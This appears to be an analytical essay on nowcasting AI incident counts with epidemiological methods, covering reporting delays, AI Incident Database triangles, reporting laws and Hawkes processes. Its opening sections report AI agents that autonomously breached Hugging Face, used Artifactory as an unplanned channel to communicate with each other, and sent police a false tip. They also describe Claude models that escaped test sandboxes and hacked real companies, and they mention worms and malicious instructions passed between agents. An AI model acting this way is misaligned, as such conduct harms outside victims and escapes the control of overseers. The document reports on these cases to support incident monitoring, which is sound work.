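Neither set of measurements shows how long an incident goes unnoticed. Several cases from 2026 do, because AI companies described them in unusual detail.

The incident reported most quickly was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion began on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected it earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the models had apparently been active on the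 open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

The public therefore learned of the attack after five days and of the developer after ten. The AIID had a record of the attack by the end of July, at most 20 days after it began. Few incidents are likely to be reported this fast. The victim was a technology company that could recognise an AI agent at work, and it chose to publish before finishing its investigation.

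A technical report by OpenAI describes two earlier episodes as background to the Hugging Face intrusion. Both involved Artifactory, a tool for storing and sharing software packages. In May, agents used it in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Outsiders might never have heard of either episode without the Hugging Face intrusion.

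The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia's police took much longer to emerge. Anthropic told the police after 81 days and the public after 83. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had the tip all along, but it ended up as spam and never reached investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Nothing in the message showed that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

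In both cases the victim had evidence of the event before knowing which company's AI was behind it, but sometimes the victim notices nothing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had hacked three companies, two of which had not noticed, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026).

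Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later, much larger search and describes four incidents, all in tests that the same partner had built. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, which an editor could reasonably count as one incident or four.

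Anthropic writes in its assessment of the incidents that Claude never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions. The evidence was in the transcripts, and the delay lasted until somebody searched them.

Outsiders could not easily work out how long that was. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked what period the 141,006 runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. The office listed these among the questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully. An analyst needs the dates of the runs to put the incidents in the right rows of a reporting triangle.

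Audits like this produce a pattern that the usual delay models do not describe. Suppose one unnoticed incident happens in a company's tests every month, and the company searches its transcripts at the end of June and December. From January to May, the monthly count is zero, and so is a simple nowcast. At the end of June, the company finds six incidents at once, with delays of up to six months. If the company never searches, these incidents are never counted, which is a problem of ascertainment rather than delay.

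Companies can also hold back cases they already know about and publish them together. A September threat report from Anthropic (2026) describes criminals and other attackers misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The report came out about nine months after the earliest case and about one month after the latest. A case's delay therefore depends partly on how long before the next report it happened.

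Detection is likely to become faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent tests and found that models had made use of several configuration errors, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. If the classifier works, it will prevent some incidents and shorten the delay for others. Estimates based on delays from before mid-2026 would then understate how complete recent counts are.

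More late discoveries are likely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that was still open when Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, so this was a hazard at most. But the company has since revised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

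### What the law requires

A legal deadline can shorten the delay. California, for example, requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report any collision within ten days of when it happens. Counting from the collision is reasonable because a company usually knows at once that its car has hit something.

The newer AI laws start the clock later, when the company learns of the incident.

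| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The company becomes aware of the incident | At most four months old |
| EU code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company becomes aware that its model was involved | In use; the Act's underlying duty dates from August 2025 |
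| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The company discovers the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (frontier models) | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Under the AI Act's original timetable, it was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even without a postponement, there would have been only four months for any reports to be filed under Article 73.

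For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report can be brief. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

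None of these deadlines limits the time before detection. A company that discovers an incident after 66 days and reports it 15 days later meets a 15-day deadline, but the total delay is 81 days, as long as Philadelphia's police waited to hear from Anthropic. A company that searches its logs only twice a year can meet every deadline and still report some incidents six months after they happened. A strict deadline could even discourage a company from looking for incidents, since it applies only to those the company has found.

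The reports also go to governments. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the European reports go to different parts of the EU system and nobody has a mandate to combine or publicly share them. The Californian and New York laws do not require public disclosure either, and apply to only a handful of developers and a narrow range of severe events. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

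California goes further and exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the information. A yearly total could show roughly how many serious incidents the public record had missed, but it could not be used to fill in a monthly reporting triangle.

For now, the deadlines mostly affect how soon governments learn of incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Such deadlines would improve public estimates only if the authorities also released the reports, or at least their dates. California's vehicle regulator already publishes its collision reports, so researchers can compare them with press coverage.

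## What does delay correction give on real AI incident data?

The AIID publishes no reporting triangle, but its quarterly roundups contain enough data to build one. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 and the three that followed list 466 records, nearly all with an incident date. Applying the chain ladder to these records suggests that, at the end of July 2026, the database held only about half of the incidents from the previous three months. But the estimate depends heavily on what the editors happened to be working on.

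### A triangle of real incidents

| Quarter of occurrence | Added Aug–Oct 2025 | Added Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Added Feb–Apr 2026 | Added May–Jul 2026 | In the database on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | 26 | 19 | 19 | 19 | |
| May–Jul 2025 | 27 | 9 | 8 | 13 | |
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 48 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 85 |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | | 62 | 28 | 17 | 107 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | | | 45 | 28 | 73 |
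| May–Jul 2026 | | | | 56 | 56 |
| No date | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | |
| Total added | 101 | 108 | 109 | 148 | |

The first two rows lack whatever editors added before August 2025, so only the four later quarters have a complete history.

Additions of old incidents show no sign of stopping. Editors added 26 records of incidents from before May 2025 in the first of these quarters and 19 in each of the next three. The row for May to July 2025 rises in the last quarter, from 8 to 13. In a triangle of disease reports, the counts in both rows would normally have dwindled with time.

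### The chain-ladder estimate

The three quarters from August 2025 to April 2026 have each had at least one further quarter of data entry. In the first further quarter, their combined total grew from 155 records to 228, a factor of 1.471. In the second, the total for the two oldest grew from 155 to 181, a factor of 1.168. Only August to October 2025 has had a third, in which its total grew from 74 to 85, a factor of 1.149. Applying all three factors to the 56 records for May to July 2026 gives 56 × 1.471 × 1.168 × 1.149, or about 110.

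| Quarter of occurrence | In the database on 31 July 2026 | Multiplier | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2025 | 85 | 1 | 85 | |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 107 | 1.15 | 123 | 2 |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | 73 | 1.34 | 98 | 4 |
| May–Jul 2026 | 56 | 1.97 | 110 | 12 |

The recorded counts fall by almost half between the winter quarter and the latest one. The estimates fall by only a tenth over the same period, and they rise over the last two quarters. So the correction removes most of the apparent decline, as it should.

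These counts are what the database should hold three quarters after the quarter in which the incidents happened, and editors keep adding records after that. In the roundup for August to October 2025, 11% of the dated records were of incidents from four or more quarters earlier. That share rose to 12%, 17% and then 22% in the next three roundups. If between 11% and 22% of the incidents from May to July 2026 are also added that late, the eventual total will be between 124 and 142.

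### Why the estimate is unstable

Mack's formula gives a standard error of 12 for the latest quarter, which implies a 95% range of about 88 to 133. I would not rely much on that range, because the calculation is based on only six growth factors.

 

The last step has only one factor, which is not enough to estimate how much such factors vary, so the formula has to extrapolate from the earlier steps.

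The factors are also rising from one quarter's incidents to the next. Totals grew by a factor of 1.35, then 1.45, then 1.62 in the first quarter after the incidents, and by 1.14, then 1.19 in the second. If the most recent factors are the better guide, the estimate for May to July 2026 is 124.

An analyst who had used the method earlier would have been too low every time:

| Date of the estimate | Quarter of occurrence | Predicted total three months later | Actual total |
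|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 84 | 90 |
| 30 April 2026 | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 102 | 107 |
| 30 April 2026 | Feb–Apr 2026 | 63 | 73 |

In April, the analyst would also have had no basis for expecting more records from August to October 2025. Editors then added 11.

Editors added 39 more records from May to July 2026 than in the quarter before, probably because they entered data faster. Comparing records of the same age, only 11 of the extra records were of incidents from the current quarter. There was no increase for the previous quarter, 8 more for the quarter before that, and 16 more for older incidents. The other 4 have no date. An increase spread along a whole diagonal like this suggests that the cause is the editors' work. Eight of the current quarter's records came from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press, and without them the quarter would have had only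 three more than the previous quarter had at the same age.

The direction of the latest change depends on how an analyst treats this:

| Assumption | Feb–Apr 2026 | May–Jul 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73 | 56 | −23% |
| Chain ladder on all records | 98 | 110 | +13% |
| Chain ladder using only the latest growth factors | 100 | 124 | +24% |
| Chain ladder without the 15 Kosovo records | 93 | 91 | −2% |
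| Chain ladder with the newest roundup scaled down to the previous pace | 83 | 74 | −11% |

The last row assumes that editors worked 36% faster on everything and that none of the extra records reflect more incidents. Those assumptions are probably too strong, but the roundups do not rule them out. The row's estimate of 74 is well outside Mack's range. The data are consistent with a rate that hardly changed in the first half of 2026, but they are too weak to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

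The pace of additions to the AI Incident Database has kept changing. According to its blog, the database added "over sixty" incidents in June and July 2025, or a little more than 30 a month. From May to July 2026 it added 49 a month. In mid-November 2026 its front page showed Incident 1828, a number 210 higher than at the end of July, which works out at about 60 a month. The same page featured a bus that hit a wall in Japan on 9 November and a romance scam in Taiwan that began in 2022.

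Some of the newer records belong in the triangle's recent rows. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page includes Incident 1783, which editors added after July and which covers the suicide of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon on 22 April 2026. The page also includes Incident 1627, the Claude Opus 4.7 attack mentioned earlier. That record is dated 30 July, the day Anthropic first disclosed such break-ins. The attack probably happened before then, so it may belong in an earlier quarter.

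The chain ladder makes predictions that anyone can check. It predicts that from August to October 2026, editors will add about 26 records of incidents from May to July, 12 from February to April and 16 from the winter quarter. If the faster pace continues, all three figures are probably too low.

### Scaling up part of a year

A cruder way to estimate an annual total is to scale up the year so far. On 31 July 2026, the four roundups contained 166 incidents from the first seven months of the year. Multiplying by 12/7 gives 285. This treats the seven months as complete, although the latest three were only about half recorded. Correcting each period with the chain ladder before scaling up raises the seven-month total to about 251 and the annual estimate to 430. Both estimates assume that the rest of the year will resemble the start. The uncorrected one is a third lower because it leaves out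 late entries.

### From corrected counts to phases

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes a more ambitious use of delay correction, with the aim of placing each type of AI incident in one of six phases, much as health agencies did with COVID-19. The phases are no evidenced occurrence; rare occurrence; rapid expansion; endemic and unmitigated; endemic and mitigated; and rare and mitigated. Each would call for a different government response, ranging from watching for early signs to audits and mandatory reporting.

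They used a copy of the AIID from 13 October 2025, with 1,200 incidents and 5,300 news reports, which a language model had sorted by type of risk. They chose two types for close study: the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents already mentioned, and 296 incidents with deepfakes from March 2017 to September 2025. The analysis has five steps:

1. Count the incidents in each month.
2. Correct the latest months for late reports, using the time from incident to publication. The correction covers six months for vehicles and four for deepfakes, and leaves out records with invalid delays, typically 8% to 13% of the total.
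3. Adjust for exposure, using miles driven for vehicles and the popularity of eight open-source tools for deepfakes.
4. For deepfakes, adjust for public attention, using Google searches.
5. Look for changes of level in the result and assign a phase to each month.

For the last step, the researchers used PELT on the deepfake series and mainly a hidden Markov model on the vehicle series. A hidden Markov model assumes that a series switches between a few unobserved states and estimates which state it is in each month. The vehicle counts were too sparse for this, with no more than four incidents in any month and none in 57% of months, so each state came close to representing a single count. The researchers acknowledge this and kept six states only to match the six phases.

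The phase rules have a similar problem with small counts. A month with at least one incident counts as "rapid expansion" if the three-month trend exceeds 0.05 standard deviations a month. With so few incidents, the trend passes that limit whenever the last of the three months has at least one more incident than the first. The researchers' latest classification for vehicles, in February 2025, was rapid expansion, based on a corrected count of four incidents, but they forecast a return to about 0.8 a month.

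### The changepoint in deepfakes

PELT divided the deepfake series into three parts, with breaks in July 2020 and March 2022. The researchers treat the first two parts as one long dormant period. From March 2022 the adjusted series stayed above its earlier level for all 43 remaining months, and they classify this period as endemic and unmitigated. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, which the researchers take as evidence that the underlying risk rose before the counts showed it.

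The evidence for a lasting increase is convincing, since the average rose from 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month to 6.5. The March 2022 date is less convincing. When the researchers reran the analysis with the same main settings to check the exposure measure, the data split into four parts instead of three, with the main break in September 2021. They link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their list of tools they attribute a "viral explosion" in 2023 to Roop.

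Two technical choices also affect the adjusted series. The formula as printed takes the logarithm of each month's count, which is undefined for zero, and most months before 2022 had no incidents. The researchers must have replaced those zeros with some other value, which affects how low the early years appear. They also did not use the regression setting that fitted the counts best, because it left too little variation for PELT to analyze. They report that the break appears under either setting.

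Delay correction has little effect on this result because, as the researchers point out, the four corrected months make up less than a tenth of the final 43. It matters much more for estimating what is happening now. With a lower penalty, PELT finds five parts, and the last covers only the eight months from February to September 2025, half of which are corrected. The count was at its highest in that period, 13.2 incidents a month, but the adjusted risk was falling because the exposure measure had grown even faster. Three forecasting models, all fitted to the corrected counts, predicted 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

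### A test against mandatory collision reports

Official counts exist for autonomous vehicle collisions but not for deepfakes. The researchers compared mandatory collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) with vehicle incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, while the DMV received reports of up to 22 collisions a month.

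The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting the AIID series to allow for late press coverage raised it to at most 0.199, at two months. No shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant correlation, so a constant delay does not explain the mismatch.

Small numbers would weaken the correlation even if journalists picked collisions at random. If collisions average nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and one in eleven reaches the AIID, the expected correlation is about 0.47. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.123, with a 95% range of roughly −0.1 to 0.3. The AIID's vehicle incidents are evidently not a random sample of California's collisions, which is to be expected because the AIID covers the whole world and includes events other than collisions.

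The researchers then applied the phase rules to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. In 46 months the phases could not match, because the AIID had no vehicle incident, which the rules classify as "no evidenced occurrence", and the DMV series never falls into that phase. In the other 39 months the phases agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, which is better than the headline figure but still poor. These figures need checking, because the paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74.

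PELT found three changepoints in the AIID series and five in the DMV series, of which two matched:

| Changepoint | AIID | DMV |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | | Yes |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | | Yes |
| October 2022 | Yes | |
| August 2023 | | Yes |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

Even the two matches may make the method look better than it is. The researchers chose PELT's penalty for vehicles partly by how well the changepoints matched known events. The November 2024 changepoint also falls within the last six months of the series, where delay correction raises the AIID counts, so the correction could have helped produce it.

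The DMV and AIID records can move in opposite directions, as they did for Cruise, a robotaxi company. Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV data dropped from six to eight a month to almost none, and PELT detected the change. The average level of the AIID series rose over the next six months, which the researchers attribute to the press coverage. Correcting for late reports would not remove this difference, because the AIID was not measuring the same thing as the DMV data.

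### What the correction leaves out

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* does not correct for the time editors take to add an incident, and the roundups give a rough idea of how much this matters. They contain 15 incidents from August and September 2025 with "deepfake" in the title. Editors had added 7 of them by the end of October and added the other 8 over the next nine months. At the end of October, the correct multiplier for those two months was therefore at least 15/7, or about 2.1. An analyst who considered only publication delays would have treated both months as mostly complete. Selecting incidents by title is not the same as using the researchers' classification, but that difference can't explain the whole gap.

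The limit of five on the multiplier seems inconsistent with the delays measured in the paper. With a median delay of one day, at least 48% of a month's deepfake incidents should have a published report by the end of the month, so the multiplier should never exceed about 2.1. The correction may never have reached the limit, but the paper does not give the monthly multipliers needed to check this.

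For vehicles, the six-month window misses the long tail of the fitted delay curve, and waiting for an editor adds further delay. Incident 1537, in which two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed to a cyclist's injury, happened on 16 February 2025, in the last month of the vehicle series. Editors added it between May and July 2026, at least 14 months later. At an average of 0.6 incidents a month, one late record hardly changes the long-run rate, but it can change a month's classification under the phase rules.

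The vehicle correction may also have been too large. The series ends in February 2025, but the copy of the database dates from October. If the vehicle counts came from that copy, reports for even the latest month had more than seven months to arrive. If the correction treated that month as new, it would have inflated a count that was already fairly complete.

The trend also depends on which date the researchers count by. For vehicle incidents, they found an upward trend of 44% roughly every 37 months when they counted by the date of the incident, but a decline when they counted by the date of the report.

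### The case for expert judgement

The researchers conclude that no calculation of this kind can determine the phase by itself. They propose that a panel of experts decide, using the incident data and its knowledge of the technology and where companies have deployed it.

They illustrate this with the vehicle data. They leave out Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising the car, and concentrate on California. From the remaining reports, they pick out three turning points: a Waymo collision in February 2016, Cruise's first serious crash in June 2022 and the accident that led to its suspension in October 2023. They argue that these mark when companies began, expanded and cut back their services. The approach makes good use of details that a monthly count omits, such as the company and the place.

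But this is not yet a test of expert judgement, because the researchers convened no panel and had already compared the AIID data with the DMV's when they chose the turning points. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. They acknowledge that the turning points reflect changes in deployment, not in the risk per mile. An expert who made the same assumption would be slow to notice a software update that made the cars more dangerous.

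News reports can also present an expert's statement as stronger evidence than it is. In February 2026 Atherton wrote in a roundup that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as the researchers recount, the Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Atherton's statement was an editor's reading of 108 newly added records, of which 62 described incidents from that quarter.

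## Do AI incidents cause further incidents, as infections do?

The reproduction number *R* only makes sense where one event can cause another, and most AI incidents probably don't cause others. An analyst can still put incident counts into the renewal equation, and the resulting estimate of *R* can easily look like evidence of spread.

### A reproduction number without transmission

Suppose that every use of an AI model carries the same small chance of harm, that no incident affects any other, and that use grows by 5% a month. Incidents then grow by 5% a month too. If there are *I* incidents this month, there were *I* · e^(−*rs*) incidents *s* months ago, where the growth rate *r* is ln 1.05, or 0.0488 a month. Put into the renewal equation, these counts give

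*I* = *R* · Σ *w*(*s*) · *I* · e^(−*rs*)

The count *I* cancels, which leaves

*R* = 1 / Σ *w*(*s*) · e^(−*rs*)

*The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* gives the same formula with an integral in place of the sum. If every generation interval has the same length *T*, the formula reduces to *R* = e^(*rT*). *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses this reduced form for two mosquito-borne viruses.

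The growth rate comes from the data. The weights *w*(*s*) do not, because incidents that don't cause each other have no generation interval. The analyst has to pick one, and the choice determines the answer:

| Assumed generation interval | Σ *w*(*s*) · e^(−*rs*) | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.952 | 1.05 |
| Six months | 0.746 | 1.34 |
| Half after one month, half after eleven | 0.769 | 1.30 |
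| Twelve months | 0.557 | 1.80 |

All four values are for the same incidents, none of which caused another. More data would narrow the 95% range without correcting the error. With 2,000 incidents in the window and an assumed interval of six months, the range for *R* would be 1.28 to 1.40.

The AIID added 109 records in one quarter of 2026 and 148 in the next. If the interval between an incident and the incidents it causes is three months, that growth gives an *R* of 1.36. A six-month interval gives 1.84 if the growth continues. But much of the increase may have come from editors working faster.

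The growth rate does not have this problem. In *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) simulated an Ebola epidemic and analysed it with a generation interval a third too short. The estimates of *R* shifted, but the growth rates calculated from them hardly changed. Parag and colleagues still consider *R* more informative when the interval is accurate and the assumptions about transmission hold. Neither condition has been established for AI incidents, so the counts can support only a growth rate, such as 5% a month.

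### Common causes

AI incidents can cluster in time because they share a cause, even if none of them causes another. Similarly, people who drink from the same contaminated well may all fall ill in the same week without infecting one another. Contaminated sprouts were a shared source of this kind in Germany's 2011 *E. coli* outbreak. For AI incidents, the shared source could be a flaw in a widely used model or the release of a tool that makes some type of fraud easy.

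The four incidents from Anthropic's larger search of its transcripts, for example, could have happened without one causing the next, because one partner had built all the tests.

In the renewal equation, a common cause looks like a brief epidemic. Suppose unrelated incidents run at 10 a month until a new image generator raises them to 30 a month from January. If the analyst assumes an interval of one month between incidents, *R* is 3 in January and 1 from February. If the analyst assumes six months, *R* is 3 from January to June, so the length of the apparent outbreak depends on the assumed interval.

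Whether incidents cause each other or share a cause matters most when somebody tries to stop them. If each month's 30 incidents caused the next month's, a new safeguard that cut *R* from 1 to 0.5 would reduce them to 15 the next month, then about 8, then about 4. If they all depended on one flaw in a model hosted on the developer's own servers, the developer could fix it for every user at once. The incidents could end the same day, although late reports would keep arriving for months.

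A developer cannot do this for software that people have already copied. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes this point about deepfake tools. Users copied them thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority could act, and nobody can recall those copies. The paper estimates that deepfake risk fell sharply after a TikTok policy of August 2020 and argues that platforms can still act as chokepoints. But this evidence is weak because the database had only about one deepfake incident every three to five months at the time.

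A lasting source of incidents is different from contagion, in which one incident causes another. Deepfake incidents could persist for years because the tools remain available, even if no user ever learned from another's crime.

### Incidents that do spread

Some AI incidents probably cause others. A fraudster who hears that a cloned voice fooled one family may try the same trick on another. People share prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and others use them to do harm. AI agents also read each other's messages and files, so a malicious instruction in one agent's output can change what another agent does. Such channels can open without anyone planning them. OpenAI, for example, found agents communicating through a software-package store in ways it had not expected.

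The clearest case so far is a research demonstration of a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available AI models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads, according to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Each infected machine can infect others, so a reproduction number would have its ordinary meaning. Matias and Zhang add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, many able to browse the web or control a computer, so harmful instructions have more systems to spread to.

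It isn't always clear whether AI incidents cause one another or share a common source. If a hundred people misuse a prompt after reading the same forum post, the post is a common source, like a contaminated well. The misuse is contagious only if people who succeed with the prompt pass it on, or if their success inspires others. Similarly, fifty scams have a common source if one criminal sold the same kit to all fifty scammers, but they form a chain if each scammer copied the one before.

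Another difficulty is that an editor might well record a worm that infects a thousand computers as one incident, just as the AIID has one record for more than 8,000 wrongful Discord bans. A monthly count of incidents would then not show the worm's spread from computer to computer.

Worms and copied scams also spread at different speeds. A worm might move between machines in minutes, while a fraudster may need weeks to hear about a scam and set up a copy. If an analyst pooled the two, a single generation interval would not describe either one well.

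### The self-exciting process

Since some incidents may spread and most probably don't, a realistic model has to allow for both. The usual choice is a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process:

*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + *n* · Σ *h*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

Here *λ*(*t*) is the rate of incidents at time *t*, and *μ* is the background rate of incidents not triggered by earlier ones. The sum runs over all earlier incidents, at times *tᵢ*. The function *h* is the distribution of delays between an incident and those it triggers, and it integrates to 1. The branching ratio *n* is the average number of further incidents that each incident triggers directly.

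This is very close to the renewal equation. Epidemiologists who study a country with infected travellers add the imported cases:

expected *I*(*t*) = *μ*(*t*) + *R* · Σ *w*(*s*) · *I*(*t* − *s*)

The imported cases correspond to the background, the generation interval to *h*, and *R* to *n*. *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process* (Mishra, Berah and colleagues, 2020) derives the renewal equation from a model of individual infections, extends it to imported cases, and estimates both parts from South Korean COVID-19 data. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) shows a similar equivalence for a finite population, with the basic reproduction number of an epidemic model equal to the branching ratio of the matching Hawkes process.

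Leaving out the background forces the model to explain every incident by an earlier one. If *n* is below 1 and nothing else changes, the total settles at *μ*/(1 − *n*). A steady 50 incidents a month could therefore be

- 50 background incidents and no triggering (*n* = 0),
- 40 background incidents that lead to 10 more (*n* = 0.2), or
- 10 background incidents that lead to 40 more (*n* = 0.8).

The basic renewal equation gives an *R* of 1 in all three cases, but preventing one background incident would prevent a total of one incident in the first case, an average of 1.25 in the second and an average of 5 in the third.

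Epidemiologists face the same problem with diseases that people catch from animals. Saldaña, Stollenwerk and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling spillover dynamics*, simulated one disease that never passed between people and another with an *R* of about 0.9. The two produced almost the same pattern of human cases, although the rate of infection from animals was a hundred times as high for the first disease.

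Outside events can also change the background rate. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) models cyberattacks as events that can trigger further attacks, with a background rate that rises each time a software vulnerability is published. The same structure would suit AI incidents, with model releases in place of vulnerabilities.

An ordinary self-exciting process cannot represent incidents that prevent others. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) defines the triggering function as always positive, so every event raises the rate. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the company suspended its tests within nine days. Cruise's collisions dropped to almost none after it suspended operations in 2023. Serious accidents may well reduce the number of later ones when a single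 company controls the whole fleet.

### Why a changing background looks like spread

Counts alone cannot separate triggered incidents from background incidents, which happen regardless of what came before. Timing can help, because triggered incidents follow earlier ones after typical delays. This works well when the background rate is constant. If the rate rises for a while, incidents cluster, and a model with a constant background rate can fit the clustering only as triggering.

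This error can be large. In a steady self-exciting process whose triggered events follow quickly, the variance of the monthly counts is about 1/(1 − *n*)² times their mean. Suppose that incidents occur independently, at an average of 2 a month for one year and 8 a month for the next. The monthly counts then have a mean of 5 and a variance of 14, of which 5 is ordinary Poisson variation and 9 comes from the change in rate. An analyst who fitted the formula to the variance-to-mean ratio of 2.8 would get an *n* of 0.40 and conclude that earlier incidents had triggered 40% of the total, when in fact they had triggered none.

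Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, found the same error on a larger scale in finance. They simulated trading days in which price changes arrived independently, at the average rate of a real day, so none triggered another. They then joined the days into two-month series covering 1998 to 2012. The fitted branching ratio was still close to 1 for almost the whole period, as if nearly every price change had been triggered by an earlier one. The usual goodness-of-fit check did not reveal the error.

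Even modest changes in the background rate had a large effect on the estimate of *n*. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two series that both had a true *n* of 0.5 but background rates 40% apart, they estimated *n* at 0.9. Changes of that size would not be unusual for AI incidents, whose background rate can shift with every election or popular new product.

In simulations for a study of crime, *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) found that leaving out local conditions that affect crime could lead a model to overestimate both how likely events were to trigger others and how long that effect lasted.

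The best available remedy is to fit both explanations and compare them. Sornette (2026) does this in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, with one model in which the branching ratio *n* jumps temporarily and another in which the background rate does. The dates of the jump are equally free to vary in both. He tested the method on 200 simulated series in which only the background rate had surged, to five times its usual level. A method that considered only triggering wrongly found a period with *n* above 1 in 2.5% of the series. Including the background explanation reduced that to 0.5%, but also lowered the share of real episodes detected from 78% to 71%.

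These results depend on knowing how quickly triggered events follow. In a related test without the rival explanation, assuming delays twice as long as the true ones raised the share of false findings from 4% to 34%. An analyst can estimate the delays from the same data, but then the estimate of *n* becomes unreliable. In one simulated series, Sornette estimated *n* at 1.71 when the events had produced 1.28 each, although the estimated growth rate was almost exactly right.

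The method also needs the background to change more slowly or more distinctly than triggering does. If both happen over similar periods, Sornette writes, only outside information can tell them apart. AI incidents seem to have this problem. A copied scam might follow the original by some weeks, and a new tool might take about as long to gain users.

Imprecise dates can also create false clustering. Filimonov and Sornette found this effect in stock exchange records that group several events under one timestamp. The AIID has a similar problem on a scale of weeks, because its editors seem to enter the first of the month when they don't know the day.

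### What the incident records allow

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* is the only paper described here that tried to fit Hawkes processes to AI incidents. It evaluated them for its two case studies but did not adopt them because the data were too sparse for reliable estimates. It suggests further tests on real and simulated incidents.

Their vehicle data show little sign of triggering. The monthly counts had a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62, a ratio of 1.2, and a model that allowed for extra variation fitted hardly better than a Poisson model. If quick triggering caused all the excess variance, *n* would be about 0.09. It would be lower if the background rate also changed over time. This calculation could still miss slow copying that takes place over many months.

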